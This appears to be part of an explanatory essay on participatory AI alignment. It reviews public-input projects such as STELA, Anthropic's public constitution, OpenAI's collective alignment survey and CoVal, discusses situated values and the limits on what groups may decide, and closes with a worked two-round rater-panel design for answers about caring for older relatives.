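STELA is the only one of the four designed to hear from under-represented communities. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes its focus groups as deliberative, meaning that participants discussed the questions instead of just voting. According to Peter and Devlin's *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), the small groups had room for debate and the pay appears to have been good. But STELA's researchers chose the dialogues and themes, and they merged the groups' rules into one list. One rule, that a model should not pretend to know the user personally, is sensible for a bank's chatbot but less so for a game character who has spent 30 hours with the player. STELA had 44 participants, too few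 to show how common a view is, so it is better suited to collecting people's reasons for their views.

#### A constitution written by the public

Huang and colleagues worked with Anthropic, which already trained its models on a written list of principles. Participants voted on other people's statements and could add their own after at least 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a list of principles can't fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275. The researchers admitted only people who had already read about generative AI or discussed it, and they could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's data.

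To choose among the statements, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement then received a score:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

The cutoff for including a statement was 0.723. A statement that 90% of both groups support scores 0.81 and is included. One that 98% of one group and 60% of the other support scores 0.59 and fails, even though about 85% of all participants agree with it because the first group is larger. Where two large blocs disagree, either can stop a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule.

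The objection is right for a small community. Suppose 20 participants, 2% of the sample, all oppose a statement that 95% of everyone else supports, and the software has placed them in the larger group of about 700. The statement's score falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, and they would need about 120 allies to keep it out. If the software had recognised them as a third group, their unanimous opposition would have reduced the score to zero. But each person voted on only about 34 statements, so a 2% community would have cast fewer than three votes on the average statement, too few to detect a pattern.

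The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which is the clearest sign that a particular principle affected the model's behaviour.

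Human raters seem to have judged Anthropic's version slightly more harmless than the public's, by 22 Elo points, or about 53 wins in 100 comparisons, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well across the whole political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles, and they trained only one model on each list. Training another on a list from a different random sample would show how much of the change came from the public's views and how much from any change of wording.

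#### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked each participant to rank answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. Three of the four answers to a prompt represented different opinions about how to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the ranking model was trained on human preference data. OpenAI says this training probably affects how it interprets the rules.

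A reasoning model and a researcher separately proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined a popular request for political content tailored to individuals, citing the risk of mass targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

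In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the same participants had rated or written, an average of 15.4 for each prompt. They also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views in the pool. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include its Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary. The short version includes neither criterion but keeps one about effects on gender equality.

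The people most affected by that answer are women in polygynous households. About 17 people on average judged each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues don't describe matching prompts to people with experience of the subject, so there may well have been no such woman among them. Participants could add their own criteria, but other participants didn't see them. If one person recognised a harm the others had missed, the study recorded it but didn't find out whether the others would have agreed once told.

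The criteria carried over to other people. Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank fresh answers, and both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time.

### One word, two communities

In the pilot by Soni and colleagues, participants first practised on an unrelated subject, so that the examples wouldn't suggest what to look for. They then asked a history tutor whatever they liked, labelled the qualities they saw in its answers, grouped the labels and met to agree, without voting, on the most relevant ones.

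In a pilot with MIT students and Indian professionals, the students labelled a single answer about Thanksgiving "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the professionals mostly meant religious or colonial bias, while the students meant the treatment of slavery and Indigenous peoples. A developer who only counted the labels would have wrongly concluded that the groups agreed. The groups weren't representative, and early participants produced unhelpful labels such as "summary" until the researchers improved the participants' training. Nobody has yet trained a model on the results to find out whether students prefer it.

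Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, offer a theory of why this happens. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they can know, and argue that values are situated. The same value can vary in three ways:

- People interpret it differently. Some regard the claim that immigrants cause all of a country's problems as hate speech, and others as a political opinion.
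- People need different means to achieve it. Protecting the worst-off may require a lender to avoid approving loans that people can't repay, and a hospital to avoid missing illnesses.
- People rank it differently against other values, such as hate speech against freedom of speech.

Recruiting raters by age, sex and nationality is not enough. Arzberger and colleagues describe a rater under acute stress who picks a sympathetic answer over practical advice. Because the data don't include the rater's situation, the reward model learns that people in general prefer sympathy. Arzberger and colleagues propose "situated annotation", in which developers record judgements together with the raters' reasons and circumstances, and keep collecting this information from users after release.

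The objection is practical, since no developer can record every factor that shapes a situation. Arzberger and colleagues accept that these factors are nearly infinite, but reply that many situations have enough in common to be handled together. Recording a rater's mood, religion and finances would also create a sensitive file, and the people with most reason to fear one often belong to the communities a developer wants to hear from. A more modest approach would record only the circumstances that matter for the topic. For the care-home prompt, that might be whether the rater has ever given or needed daily care.

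### Consultation without power

All of these projects leave the final decision with the researchers or the company. Peter and Devlin place most such efforts, including STELA and the work by Huang and colleagues, at the "consultative" end of participation, where people contribute views but can't determine the finished model. They report that Anthropic later adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for. In a 2020 paper, Sloane and colleagues described the risk of "participation-washing", in which a company presents cheap or free labour as inclusion while denying communities real influence. Even sincere consultation can give a company unearned legitimacy.

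OpenAI could have declined the participants' request in good faith, because participants judged single prompts and had no reason to consider what tailored political messages would do if a model wrote millions of them. But OpenAI decided what to do with the results after seeing them, which is a weakness. A company could commit itself beforehand, as it could with specialists' advice, by stating which questions participants will settle and which they will only advise on.

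Peter and Devlin want to go further and move control out of the companies. They argue that alignment should fit its context, leave room for conflicting views and involve the people it affects, and they work through two invented cases. In the first, a chatbot informs voters before an election. They favour central oversight by democratic institutions, with parties and citizens taking part, because voters might end up in echo chambers if each party ran its own model. They also want the chatbot's answers to present a range of reasonable views.

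In the second, a language model speaks for the characters in a video game, some of whom belong to marginalised groups. Peter and Devlin suggest that each community train its own small add-on to a shared model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores only the changes to the original. The community would license the add-on to game studios and could withdraw the licence if a studio misused it in a story. Peter and Devlin cite the Māori community's licensing of its own data as a precedent.

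This kind of control gives a community leverage that consultation doesn't, because the studio loses something if it ignores the community. It also costs more, and Peter and Devlin acknowledge that many communities lack the money and technical skill to train an add-on. Their proposal is also untested. It suits the game better than the care-home prompt, where the user is a daughter at home and no one can ask her to license her mother's point of view.

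### What participation asks of people

*Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that participation can become exploitative without pay, clear intentions or a long-term relationship. Members of an affected community provide knowledge the developer can't get elsewhere, so paying them less than a specialist would be hard to justify. Some of the work is also distressing. Ziems and colleagues note that safety workers often spend long periods with disturbing material, and a community member may have lived through what the prompt describes. For *Chain of Alignment*, several parties reviewed the scripts on mental health and suicide, and participants were asked for consent at several points. A developer can also let people skip items or stop early without losing pay.

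A participant may also have to speak for a whole group. If a community is divided 60% to 40%, one representative chosen at random will express the minority view 40% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five will do so 32% of the time. Even with 15 members, the figure is 21%. A larger panel helps, but reporting the division helps more. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked people in five African communities to evaluate AI-generated stories, and held three focus groups with each community to discuss where members had agreed and disagreed. The study chose participants who identified with the community, had lived in the region and used its language. It recruited them through local networks, which probably favour people who are already well connected.

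Some of the people most affected can't take part. A person with advanced dementia can't judge pairs of answers, and a relative who does so on their behalf has their own interests. The closest substitute may be people in the early stages of the illness, who can still say what they would want later.

### Conflicts between groups, and limits on what they may choose

Older people and the relatives who care for them may want different answers. *Envisioning Communities* recommends moderated discussion to find an "overlapping consensus", a core of decisions that people with different values can all accept. Both groups might agree that the chatbot should first ask whether the older person can still make their own decisions. If there is no overlap, the developer has to give different answers in different settings, set out both positions, or make a ruling. Peter and Devlin accept that a central authority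 may sometimes have to settle such disputes.

A harder case is a group whose members agree on something that harms others. Peter and Devlin say that communities that advocate violence should arguably not get a platform, and they warn against treating every moral belief as valid in its own context. The usual solution is to fix a short list of things that no group may choose and leave everything else open.

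A limit on harm to outsiders has to exclude harmful answers outright, because a group's strong preference can outweigh a penalty. Suppose the developer subtracts 3 points from any answer that would harm outsiders. If a group's reward model scores such an answer 5 points above the alternative, the harmful answer still wins by 2. A fixed limit removes that answer before the group chooses, however strongly the group prefers it. The limit is only as reliable as the test that detects harmful answers, and the developer has to check that test separately.

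Limits should also protect people inside the group. If only heads of household were consulted in the Senegalese villages, they might decide that answers should leave out the effects on women.

Someone has to write the limits on what groups can decide, which again raises the question of who holds power. OpenAI writes its own, and says that public input is less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. González Barman and colleagues suggested international human rights as the limit, although Arzberger and colleagues note that critics consider these rights Western. A defensible list would be short, with a published reason for each entry, and the developer would ask the outsiders it protects whether it is adequate. A long list would leave groups little to decide beyond tone and forms of address.

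### A worked design in two rounds

Suppose a developer wants to improve answers to people who ask for help caring for an older relative. The developer starts with one fixed rule, that no answer may help anyone confine an older person unlawfully or take their money, and removes answers that break it before raters see them.

The rater pool has 60 people in three panels of 20. The first panel is a cross-section of the public. The second has reserved places for older people who depend on relatives for daily help, and the third for relatives who provide it. Each person judges 75 pairs of answers in the first round.

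| Part of round one | Pairs | Raters per pair | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core pairs, to compare the panels | 40 | 60 (20 from each panel) | 2,400 |
| Wide set, to cover many situations | 600 | 3 (one from each panel) | 1,800 |
| Repeated pairs, to check consistency | 5 for each rater | – | 300 |
| Total | | | 4,500 |

At four minutes a pair, the rating takes 300 hours in total, or five hours per person. The answers in each pair must differ in substance, so the developer asks a model for several replies that reflect different values.

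Before anyone rates, six people from each panel spend two half-days writing the criteria. The panels first meet separately because, as Soni and colleagues warn, group discussions can reproduce the power relations of ordinary life, and an older person may not want to contradict a carer. The criteria might include whether the answer helps anyone mislead the older person and whether a tired relative could act on it today. An ethicist and a clinician help with the wording, but they must give a written reason for deleting any criterion. Every rater can propose more criteria during the round, and the developer shows these to the others. At $25 an hour, the writing and rating together cost $11,100, excluding recruitment, transport and interpreters.

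Next, the developer trains two copies of the model. One learns from the public panel's 1,400 judgements, leaving out the repeats. The other learns from a random third of each panel's judgements, also 1,400 in total. Each copy gets about a quarter of the data that the Hard Panel model had, so finding no difference between them would prove little.

Three weeks later, the developer reports back. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) offers a precedent, since its South Asian focus groups met again after three weeks to look at images made from prompts they had suggested. In this feedback cycle, participants receive a short report, in print or read aloud, that lists the criteria the developer adopted, changed or refused, the reasons, and how each panel voted. They also see a few answers from before and after training, and say whether the criteria still mean what they intended. OpenAI left out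 this last step.

In the second round, 12 people in each panel stay and eight are new. They have the same budget, but each core pair now contains one answer from each copy, in random order and without labels. The developer has published in advance which results will change the next step:

- In round one, a core pair counts as contested if the number choosing an answer differs by at least seven between the older people's panel and the public's. If the panels held the same, evenly divided views, chance would produce one or two contested pairs in 40. Five or more is a reason to interview both panels and to write more prompts on those subjects for round two.
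- If members of a panel reverse more than a quarter of their repeated judgements, the criteria are probably unclear, and the developer rewrites them before collecting more.
- In round two, the developer counts how many of the 20 older people choose the mixed copy's answers more often than the public copy's. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about 2% of the time. If that happens and the relatives don't object, the mixed copy goes forward. The eight newcomers are a useful check, since the other 12 helped to train it.
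- If the relatives prefer the public copy as clearly as the older people prefer the mixed one, more ratings won't settle the matter. The developer publishes the split and makes a ruling under the name of whoever is responsible.
- If the older people show no preference, the next round keeps ten reserved places instead of 20. The money saved pays for a further panel that works from the developer's old guidelines, to test whether the criteria made more difference than the choice of raters.
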